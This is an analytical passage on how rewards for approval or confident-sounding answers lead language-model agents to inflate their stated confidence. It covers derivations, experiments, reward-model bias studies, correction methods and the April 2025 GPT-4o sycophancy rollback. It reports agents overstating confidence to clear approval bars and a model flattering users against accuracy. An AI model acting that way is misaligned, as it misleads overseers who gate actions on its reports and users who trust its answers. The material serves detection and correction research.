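Some AI agents work under a similar arrangement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews code changes and might report 92 per cent confidence that a change introduces a bug. The team's system automatically blocks a change when the agent's confidence is above 85 per cent. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a system acts on answers with confidence above a threshold and sends the rest for review.

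Under an *approval rule*, an agent's stated confidence determines whether it may act. The rule distorts the agent's reports only if getting permission benefited the agent during training.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, modelled an agent that gains in this way. Let *p* be the agent's belief that its action will succeed, *r* its report, and q(*r*) the chance that this report wins approval. If the agent gets approval, it receives a task reward *R* between 0 and 1, and otherwise it receives nothing. Training puts a weight of wC on the Brier score and wA on the approved task reward. Leaving out a term that the report cannot change, the expected reward is

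−wC(*r* − *p*)² + wA *R* q(*r*).

Raising *r* a little changes the first term at the rate −2wC(*r* − *p*) and the second at the rate wA *R* q′(*r*), where q′(*r*) is the slope of the approval rule at *r*. At the best report these rates add up to zero, which gives

*r* = *p* + (wA *R* / 2wC) q′(*r*).

The inflation is therefore larger when approval carries more weight relative to accuracy, when the task is more valuable, and when a slightly higher report increases the chance of approval by more.

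Suppose the chance of approval equals the report, so the slope is 1, and take wA/wC = 0.2 and *R* = 1. The inflation is then 0.1, so an agent with a belief of 0.60 reports 0.70. With wC set to 1, the agent loses 0.01 in accuracy by exaggerating and gains 0.02 from approval. For a task worth half as much, the inflation would be 0.05.

Other proper scoring rules replace the 2 in the formula with a different number. Let G(*p*) be the score that an honest reporter with belief *p* expects. Its second derivative, G″, measures how sharply the rule punishes a small misreport, and the general formula is

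*r* − *p* = wA *R* q′(*r*) / (wC G″(*r*)).

G″ is always 2 for the Brier score, but for the log score it is 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is very large when *r* is near 0 or 1. With the same weights and slope as before, an agent under the log score reports about 0.65 when its belief is 0.60, and about 0.96 when its belief is 0.95. Under the Brier score, an agent with a belief of 0.95 would report 1.

#### A fixed bar

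Many approval rules approve every report at or above a fixed bar and reject every lower one. If the bar is at 0.70 and the agent's belief is 0.50, inflating the report to 0.70 adds an accuracy penalty of wC × 0.2², or 0.04wC, and gains wA *R*. With *R* = 1, inflating increases the agent's total reward once wA/wC exceeds 0.04. I will call wA *R*/wC the prize-to-accuracy ratio. The agent inflates if its belief is below the bar by less than the square root of this ratio.

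The table shows which beliefs an agent would report as 0.70 for different values of this ratio.

| Prize-to-accuracy ratio | Beliefs reported as 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.09 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.70 |

The agent reports all other beliefs honestly. Even a tiny prize has some effect, because the agent loses almost nothing by exaggerating a belief just below the bar.

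Lovén and colleagues conclude that if some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the bar for approval, no agent can always choose the most useful action, report its true belief and get approval. This is close to true by definition, since an honest report below the bar is refused. The agent can report honestly and accept the refusal, inflate its report, or choose a safer but less useful action that it can honestly report as above the bar. An evaluator who checks only the accuracy of the reports would not notice the usefulness lost by choosing the safer action.

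Training may not find the report that earns the most reward. Under a gradual approval rule, reports slightly above the model's belief earn more than honest ones, so small increases in reward lead towards inflated reports. Under a fixed bar, a slightly higher report is less accurate and gains no approval unless it reaches the bar. A model whose reports vary little during training may therefore stay honest under a fixed bar, even when a large exaggeration would earn more.

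### Other rewards that rise with confidence

Approval affects the derivation only through the extra reward that a higher report brings. If any other reward h(*r*) depends on the stated confidence, the best report under the Brier score is

*r* = *p* + h′(*r*) / 2wC.

The extra reward could be a reward model's score. Suppose developers give the Brier score a weight of 1 and the reward model a weight of 0.4, and the reward model's average score rises steadily by 0.5 as stated confidence goes from 0 to 1. The trained model would then overstate its confidence by 0.4 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the reward model instead gave higher scores to less confident answers, the same formula would show the trained model understating its confidence.

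The relevant slope is how much the score changes when the same answer is stated more confidently. Comparing different answers could overstate this slope, because confident answers may score well by being right more often. How strongly actual reward models favour answers that sound certain is a separate empirical question.

Lovén and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF has no accuracy score of this kind, so wC is zero. Nothing then keeps the report close to the belief, and the best report is whichever one the reward model scores highest. Adding an accuracy score limits the inflation but does not remove it while the reward for confidence remains.

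### Choosing among a model's answers

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions using *best-of-N selection*, without training a model. In this method, a model writes N answers to the same question and a scoring formula picks one. Their main model was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and they gave it 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks.

The model wrote 32 answers to each task in each of five runs, 16,000 in all. The researchers took the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence report. The formula gave each answer a Brier penalty, based on whether it was correct, and a bonus if its confidence cleared the bar. They tried six values of N from 1 to 32, six ratios of the bonus weight to the accuracy weight from 0 to 4, and bars at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With five runs each, this made 540 configurations.

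When the formula chose among 32 answers, the Brier penalty was 0.113 (41 per cent) higher with the largest bonus than with no bonus. Reports also bunched just above the bar. With the bar at 0.7, the model's usual accuracy was below it on 72 of the 100 tasks. On those tasks, 66 per cent of the selected reports were between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 per cent when there was only one answer to choose from. Inflation rose with the bonus and levelled off once the bonus weighed as much as accuracy.

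Two controls suggest that the bonus caused these changes. Without the bonus, choosing among 32 answers instead of taking the first one halved the Brier penalty, lowering it by 0.277. The largest bonus therefore cancelled about two fifths of that improvement. When the researchers picked answers at random, the bonus did not change the penalty, and only 19 per cent of reports fell just above the bar.

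As predicted, inflation was also much greater on tasks where the model's accuracy was below the bar, but this is weaker evidence because the same was true when the researchers picked answers at random. The difference probably reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions.

The team repeated the procedure with two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, and all five statistical tests led to the same conclusions. Two of those tests, including the one behind the 41 per cent figure, are revised versions of tests the researchers had specified before collecting data. They disclose the change and keep both versions in their archive.

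The experiment shows that inflated reports win when a formula rewards them and the model happens to produce some, but it does not show that a model would learn to produce more of them, because no training took place. A formula that rewards answers for passing a threshold will tend to pick answers that pass it, so the direction of the result is unsurprising. The size of the effect depends on which answers were available.

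Confidence read from token probabilities also differs from the confidence a model states. The researchers first asked the model for a number, but it reported complete certainty for 93 per cent of the selected answers and 95 per cent confidence for the rest, which left almost no variation to study.

The bunching also depended on the selection formula. With another formula, which never favoured a less confident answer among those that cleared the bar, reports moved towards the top of the scale and the bunching just above 0.5 and 0.7 disappeared. An evaluator should therefore expect reports to bunch just above the bar only if something also penalises needless exaggeration.

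### Detecting inflation from outcomes

An evaluator who learns the outcomes can check the agent's calibration. If the agent's beliefs are accurate but it reports them 10 points too high, about 60 per cent of the actions it reports as 70 per cent likely to succeed will succeed. A simple test is to suspect inflation if the success rate for those actions is below 65 per cent, halfway between 60 and 70.

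Lovén and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of error. With K observations and an inflation of Δ, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the inflation are each at most e^(−KΔ²/2). Setting K to 2 ln(20)/Δ², or about 6/Δ², is enough to keep each chance to at most 5 per cent.

| Inflation | Observations that are enough |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
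| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

These numbers are conservative. A normal approximation gives about 250 observations, rather than 600, for telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one. But halving the inflation still quadruples the number of observations needed, and Lovén and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this growth for reports well away from 0 and 1. Claims of certainty are easier to check, because a single failure refutes them. If such claims are right 90 per cent of the time, about 30 observations give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

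The evaluator needs outcomes from cases where the agent reported similar confidence, during a period when it did not change. He may also never learn whether a refused action would have succeeded, although in the model every report receives an accuracy score.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), an agent running on Google's Gemini predicted success on 77 per cent of its tasks on average but succeeded on 22 per cent. By the same bound, about 20 tasks are enough to detect a gap this large (55 points). But we cannot tell from the gap alone whether the agent held false beliefs or inflated its reports.

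A calibrated agent can also mislead the evaluator. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on half its tasks and 60 per cent on the other half, and the bar for approval is 0.70. If it reports 0.75 every time, it gets approval for everything, and 75 per cent of its actions succeed. No number of outcomes would reveal a calibration error, yet the evaluator has approved all the 60 per cent tasks, which he wanted to review. To discover the problem, he needs to compare success rates on different kinds of task.

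An evaluator can test for distorted confidence reports without knowing outcomes by checking whether the reports cluster exactly at the approval threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, note that honest agents whose beliefs vary smoothly could not produce such a spike. The test works only for a fixed threshold, since a gradual approval rule may shift reports without creating a spike. For a trained model, the evaluator should look for the spike at the threshold used in training, because the model may keep reporting that value after the threshold changes.

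### Correcting the report or raising the bar

If the approval rule is gradual, an evaluator who knows the rewards can reverse the formula:

*p* = *r* − (wA *R* / 2wC) q′(*r*).

In the earlier example, he subtracts 0.10 from the report of 0.70 to recover the belief of 0.60. When the slope is the same everywhere, he can publish one correction for all reports except those at the top of the scale.

A fixed approval bar makes it impossible to recover some beliefs from the model's report. For example, with a bar at 0.70 and a prize-to-accuracy ratio of 0.09, every belief from 0.40 to 0.70 produces the same report.

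The evaluator can still make the right decisions by raising the bar. Suppose he wants to approve actions with at least a 40 per cent chance of success, his *break-even probability*. If he sets the bar at 0.40, agents with beliefs as low as 0.10 will inflate and get approval. Lovén and Tarkoma show that he should set it at the *reserve report*, where an agent exactly at break-even would find that the accuracy penalty for reaching the bar equals the value of approval. Under the Brier score,

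reserve report = break-even probability + √(wA *R*/wC).

Here the bar is 0.40 + √0.09 = 0.70. An agent with a belief of 0.41 would lose 0.29² = 0.084 by reporting 0.70 and gain 0.09 from approval, so it inflates its report and the evaluator approves. An agent with a belief of 0.39 would lose 0.31² = 0.096 for the same gain, so it reports honestly and the evaluator refuses. The evaluator approves exactly the actions he wants to approve, even though many of the reports are false.

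The same approach works for other proper scoring rules, but the reserve report changes. For a break-even probability of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.04, the reserve report is 0.80 under the Brier score and about 0.73 under the log score. The evaluator does not need to know how common each belief is, and he does not need a sharp cutoff. In the example with a reserve of 0.70, the chance of approval could rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.70, and the decisions would be the same.

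If the prize is too large, no bar can keep out every agent below break-even. With a break-even probability of 0.40, an agent at break-even faces a penalty of at most 0.6² = 0.36, so at any ratio above 0.36 some agents below break-even would gain by claiming certainty. The evaluator could then approve only a fraction of the claims of certainty and reject all lower reports. At a ratio of 0.72, approving half of these claims would halve the value of making one and restore the right cut-off, but the evaluator would lose half of the good actions. The log score avoids this problem because its penalty is unlimited.

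Raising the approval threshold helps only the person who makes that decision. A doctor who reads the same number as a patient's risk, or an insurer who uses it to set a premium, would still receive a report of 0.70 for a belief of 0.40.

#### The missing number

Both corrections require knowing the prize-to-accuracy ratio, which an evaluator who cannot see the reward does not know. If he assumes a ratio of 0.09 and sets the bar at 0.70, he will approve actions with chances of success as low as 30 per cent when the ratio is really 0.16, and refuse good actions with chances between 40 and 50 per cent when it is really 0.04. The reports look the same in both cases, with many at exactly 0.70.

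Outcomes can give a rough estimate of the ratio under strong assumptions. Suppose 55 per cent of the actions reported at exactly 0.70 succeed. If the agent's beliefs about those actions are accurate and evenly spread, the beliefs probably run from 0.40 to 0.70, which would make the ratio 0.3², or 0.09. If the beliefs are mistaken or cluster near one end of the range, the estimate will be wrong.

A developer can look up the weights, but also has to measure the slope of the confidence reward when that reward comes from a learned reward model. Lovén and Tarkoma warn that a reserve report is only as accurate as the estimate of the ratio it is based on.

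Keeping the bar secret would change the form of the distortion. If an agent thinks the bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its expected chance of approval equals its report, as in the first example. Its best report is then a constant amount above its belief, but the evaluator would still need to know the ratio to subtract that amount. The bar would also have to actually vary, or training could reveal it, and a random bar leads to worse decisions than a well-chosen one.

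### Decisions that keep reports honest

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any payment scheme that makes honest reporting optimal for this agent is a proper score minus a charge equal to the value of approval. This is the same deduction Boutilier uses, and it requires knowing the same unseen number. When a reserve report exists, the charge makes the reports honest but does not improve the decisions.

Random decisions can restore honesty in a related problem. Suppose a firm asks a disinterested expert to forecast the results of two projects, but can check only the forecast for the project it chooses. She may misreport to steer the firm towards the project she can predict better. According to Lovén and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that honesty is optimal if the firm gives every project some chance of being chosen and divides her score by the chance of the one it chose. If a project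 with a 10 per cent chance is chosen, her score for it is multiplied by ten, so on average her report no longer affects how much each forecast counts. This does not solve the approval problem, because the agent values approval itself and the evaluator cannot rescale that value as he can a score.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies an expert who both recommends an action and predicts its result. It shows that paying her for accurate predictions can lead her to recommend a worse action. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always has the same poor outcome. Under the paper's version of the Brier score, where higher is better, an honest prediction earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so she recommends the bad one.

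Their solution is to give the expert a share in the project, so that she earns more when the decision maker does. Offering her further shares at rising prices also reveals how much she expects the project to be worth, because she stops buying when the price exceeds her estimate. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if such a scheme is to keep her recommendation honest, it can strictly reward her for honestly reporting only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, which is its expected value.

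The same idea could apply to an agent that needs approval. Suppose the evaluator's break-even probability is 0.40, and the agent gains 0.6 if an approved action succeeds and loses 0.4 if it fails. With a belief of 0.30, the agent expects 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.10 from approval, so it no longer benefits from getting permission. With a belief of 0.50, it expects a gain of 0.10. The evaluator can keep the approval threshold at 0.40, and adding a Brier score rewards the agent for reporting its exact belief. An additional unseen reward for approval would lead the agent to inflate its reports again.

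Lovén and colleagues also suggest using one model to choose the action and another, trained only for accuracy, to state the confidence that determines approval. The second model isn't rewarded for approval, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the size of that reward. This works only if the second model has as much information about the action's chances as the first. If its estimates are slightly off, some actions that should have failed the test will pass, roughly in proportion to the error.

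## Reward models that favour answers sounding certain

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of a large multiple-choice exam called MMLU and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right. Afterwards the match was much worse. In its *GPT-4* announcement, OpenAI attributed the change to the post-training process as a whole, which combined RLHF with extra rewards for safety, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one reward.

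It also does not show that GPT-4's beliefs became distorted. Pretraining applies a log-score penalty to every token, so a model does best by giving each answer letter the probability it believes. RLHF rewards whole answers instead. If a model believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the answer is A and a 20 per cent chance that it is B, it gets the highest average reward by answering A every time. A student with the same belief would also write A, and we wouldn't call the student overconfident. The probability of the letter A moves towards 100 per cent while the model's belief may still be 80 per cent, and the difference shows up as an error on a calibration chart.

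*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern in three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The original and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) was not. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The paper's explanation is that only the first two versions learned from a proper scoring rule. But the paper measured confidence by how a model's answers spread over different meanings, so the same objection applies.

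A model that always answers A can still report that it is 80 per cent sure, so researchers have to ask for its confidence to find out whether preference training inflates the reported figure.

### One answer with two confidence scores

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested four open models by asking them to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two had learned only from example answers, and the other two were versions of the same models with further training on preferences. The versions with preference training mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while the others' scores varied more. The pattern was the same on five more sets of questions.

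The researchers suspected the reward models, so they tested them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the answers, drawing high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, and recorded which version each reward model graded higher.

| Condition | Comparison | Result |
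|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen against rejected, with no scores | Usually favoured the chosen answer |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen with a low score against rejected with a high score | Favoured the rejected answer much more often |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen answer with a high and a low score | Favoured the high score |
| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected answer with a high and a low score | Favoured the high score |

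The main tests used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a language model that can also grade answers because it was trained with DPO. Leng and colleagues also tested several other reward models, and all of them favoured high confidence, though by different margins. The preference weakened but did not disappear when they left out the instruction asking for a confidence score.

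The last condition is the most informative, because a good answer may deserve a high confidence score and a bad one does not. The test holds the answer fixed, which is necessary for measuring the slope in the inflation formula. But it only counts how often the high confidence score won, so it can't distinguish a reward model that always favours high scores slightly from one that always favours them heavily.

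### From a rater's choice to a trained habit

A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the trained model. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers, one plain and one hedged, and pick the plain one 60 per cent of the time. A reward model learns to grade answers so that each one's predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its grade minus the other answer's. To match the raters' 60 per cent, the plain answer's grade must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the plain answer conveys a confidence of 1.0 and the hedged one 0.6, the grade rises by about 1 for each unit of confidence.

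Reinforcement learning then amplifies this gap, *d*. If the penalty for drifting from the earlier model has weight β, the best policy multiplies the earlier odds of one answer over another by e^(*d*/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or about 58, so a model that used to hedge half the time would hedge less than 2 per cent of the time. Leng and colleagues used even weaker penalties, starting at 0.01 and 0.05, though training usually stops well short of this optimum. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer gains the same 0.41 from plain wording as a right one.

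The evidence about raters is mostly indirect. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one, but it offers no new measurements. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier research in which reward models gave negative scores to hedged statements, and infers that the human preference data are biased against uncertainty. In the same research, plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones. If that holds generally, training should push models towards plain statements rather than emphatic words like "undoubtedly".

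Raters could also produce this slope without liking confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models sound when they are wrong, hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent. A rater who wants the right answer but cannot check the facts should therefore lean towards the unhedged one. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward unhedged wording, and would keep doing so even after training had made every answer sound unhedged and the wording no longer indicated which answers were right.

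### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They collected answer pairs from 12 public datasets, keeping those with a clear difference in quality where the data allowed it, and attached both a high and a low confidence score to each answer. They trained an existing reward model to favour the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one. The retrained model favoured low confidence on rejected answers and could still tell chosen from rejected answers about as well as before.

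PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. A program cuts the confidence score out of the answer, and the reward model grades what remains. If this grade is *g*, the running average of recent grades is *a*, and the stated confidence is *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

*g* + *w*(*g* − *a*)(*s* − 0.5),

with *w* set to 2 in the main tests. Suppose the average grade is 1. An answer graded 1.5 earns 2 if the model claims full confidence and 1 if it claims none. An answer graded 0.5 earns 0 with full confidence and 1 with none.

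The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions that it answered without writing out its reasoning. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Otherwise, that sum is an upper limit on the average. MT-Bench tests general answer quality.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average stated confidence, at most | MT-Bench score |
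|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 93% | 7.34 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 94% | 8.00 |
| PPO with confidence questions, reward model uncorrected | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 100% | 7.81 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89% | 8.05 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 82% | 7.87 |

Ordinary PPO hardly changed stated confidence here, and the calibration error fell because accuracy rose. Leng and colleagues' figures for direct answers are mixed, although they conclude that PPO generally harms calibration. Llama's calibration improved on four of the six question sets, while Mistral 7B's worsened slightly on five.

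The effect is much clearer when the training prompts include a request for a confidence score. The researchers added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, and with the uncorrected reward model Llama's stated confidence rose to almost 100 per cent. On school mathematics problems, Llama got about 10 per cent right with a calibration error of 90 points, and its confidence scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The inflation formula predicts this result when training rewards confidence but not its accuracy.

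Both corrections gave lower calibration errors than ordinary PPO on all six question sets, for both Llama and Mistral, when the models answered directly. Answer quality fell slightly. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical requests, Llama scored 14.6 with ordinary PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C. Strengthening the adjustment in PPO-C by raising *w* from 0.5 to 2 cut the calibration error on common-sense questions from 15.5 to 4.6 points, but it also reduced answer quality, from 8.03 to 7.87 on MT-Bench. Using both corrections together worked no better than using one.

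Calibration improved largely because the models became less confident in right and wrong answers alike. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, we can check how often the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Confidence that carries no information would score 50 per cent. On the common-sense questions, ordinary PPO scored 58 per cent, PPO-M 56 and PPO-C 58. On science questions, Mistral with PPO-M had a calibration error of only 1 point but scored 51 per cent on this measure. It answered 89 per cent of those questions correctly, so a model that said "9 out of 10" every time would have been as well calibrated. Applying the PPO-M method to a DPO version of Mistral worked better, raising the score from 53 to 72 per cent on mathematics problems with written reasoning.

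Neither method needs an answer key or an estimate of the size of the bias, which is an advantage over subtracting the inflation from each report. PPO-M needs access to the reward model's parameters, and pairs of clearly better and worse answers. PPO-C needs only the reward model's grades, but it can remove only a separate confidence score, so a confident tone in the rest of the answer still raises the grade. Both methods treat approval as a sign that an answer is right, so if raters liked a false answer, both would teach the model to be confident about it.

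In theory, PPO-C also rewards exaggeration. Its reward is linear in *s*, so a model does best to claim full confidence when it expects an above-average grade and no confidence when it expects a below-average one. The weather forecaster who earned the probability she had assigned to the actual outcome had the same incentive. PPO-C improved calibration in these experiments, but longer training might not make the reports more honest.

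### Reward models and AI judges in 2026

Newer reward models still favour certainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. They compared plain answers ("The answer is ...") with the same answers hedged by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a reward model would grade a plain wrong answer below both a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one.

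Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged right answer above a wrong one stated plainly only 46 per cent of the time on MMLU. When both answers were wrong, it favoured the hedged one 2.4 per cent of the time. It preferred the plain version of a right answer about as often on questions where it could identify the right answer (99.7 per cent) as on those where it could not (98.6 per cent).

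Fein and colleagues also developed a correction that requires no retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed a grade.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | After correction |
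|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 points | −3.6 |

Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1 per cent. The method requires access to the reward model's internals and some matched pairs of hedged and plain answers, but its users don't have to know how large the bias is.

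Removing the confidence directions can also discard useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether the answer was right. Removing the directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so the effect on a model's reports is unknown. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training pressure towards another.

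Developers often use language models as judges in place of human raters, and these models seem to share the bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which such judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests whether confident wording misleads judges, using wrong answers that a model rewrote as statements of absolute certainty without changing the factual claim.

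The answers people receive are consistent with these rewards, although other parts of training could have the same effect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge, and only 2 per cent were emphatic. Some questions left out necessary information, such as which person or place they were about. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions, but mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed in only 27.

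## The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

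The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI notes that this feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not describe that reward or say how the rewards were weighted. The update also changed the model's use of memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. We therefore can't tell from the incident how much the thumbs reward contributed.

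Changes that look harmless could combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.4 more than a flattering one. The thumbs reward favours the flattering answer by 0.25, and some other change favours it by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and reinforcement learning then makes it steadily more common.

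OpenAI's shorter statement from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The word "disingenuous" suggests inflated reports rather than false beliefs. But neither statement describes a test that could tell the two apart, such as asking the model to judge the same plan with and without the user's opinion of it.

### Why the A/B test looked good

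Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects like mathematics and programming, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI says their concerns were more about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

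The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly found a candidate version called HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. HH had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The two accounts differ on how explicit the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to the user data.

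Those figures could not have revealed the fault. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The new reward had trained the model to get better thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A short derivation shows how misleading this can be. Let A be a model's average score on all the other rewards and T its average thumbs reward. Suppose training finds the model with the highest total reward. The old model (0) maximises A and the new one (1) maximises A + *w*T, where *w* is the weight on thumbs. Then A₀ is at least as large as A₁, because the old model had nothing else to maximise. The new model also does at least as well on the new total as the old one would, so

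*w*(T₁ − T₀) ≥ A₀ − A₁ ≥ 0.

The thumbs rating therefore cannot fall, however bad the new reward is, and it must rise more when the model loses more on the other rewards. With a weight of 0.2, a model that loses 0.1 on the other rewards must have gained at least 0.5 on thumbs. Real training does not find the exact maximum, and the April update changed other things too, but a good A/B result was likely whether or not the model had become sycophantic.

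More users would not have helped. In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, Han and colleagues gave each version of the chatbot at least a million prompts, but they had to read the answers to discover that the winning version added needless goodbyes.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Rewarding long-term satisfaction still rewards approval, though it may help where users later find out that the advice was bad. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that, by OpenAI's measure, sycophantic responses fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 with GPT-5.

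### Calibration after training for agreement

An experiment can isolate the effect of rewarding agreement, which the GPT-4o incident could not. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first was the original, and the second was trained on the correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions to show the effect of extra training alone. The third was trained on the same questions, but each prompt included a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. It received a reward of 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything else. It could also receive up to 0.5 for using words such as "definitely", a crude imitation of reward models' tendency to favour confident answers.

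Sahoo then gave all three versions 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five school and university subjects, and measured each version's confidence by the token probability of the letter it chose.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | 95% interval for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 9.7 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 9.9 points | 8.1 to 13.0 |
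| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 10.3 points | 8.2 to 13.5 |

The model trained to agree has the largest error, but it exceeds the original's by only 0.6 points and the other control's by 0.5 before rounding. The p-values are 0.38 and 0.41, so chance would produce differences this large about 40 per cent of the time. Sahoo estimates that detecting an effect of this size would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. "Collapse" describes the effect he expects from stronger training, and the differences here are far smaller.

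The experiment was also a weak test of the idea. Before training, Qwen corrected the user's mistake in two of the three answers Sahoo inspected, and he thinks this resistance limited what 750 training steps could do. The reward was unreliable because a program detected disagreement by looking for words such as "wrong" or "actually". In one correction Sahoo quotes, the model says that Keanu Reeves is an actor, not a painter. The quoted part contains none of the listed words, so it would have earned 0.2 instead of a penalty. The final test questions also didn't include a user's opinion, so the experiment measured whether training for agreement damages confidence on neutral questions, not what happens to it when a user presses for an answer.

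#### What recalibration restores

Sahoo also tried to correct the models' confidence after training. He used 200 questions with known answers to fit a formula that adjusts a model's probabilities for the four answer letters, then tested it on the other 800. For the model trained to agree, calibration error fell from 10.7 to 4.2 points and accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.3 per cent. Calibration error fell from 10.1 to 6.0 points for the original model, and to 3.7 for the model trained on correct answers.

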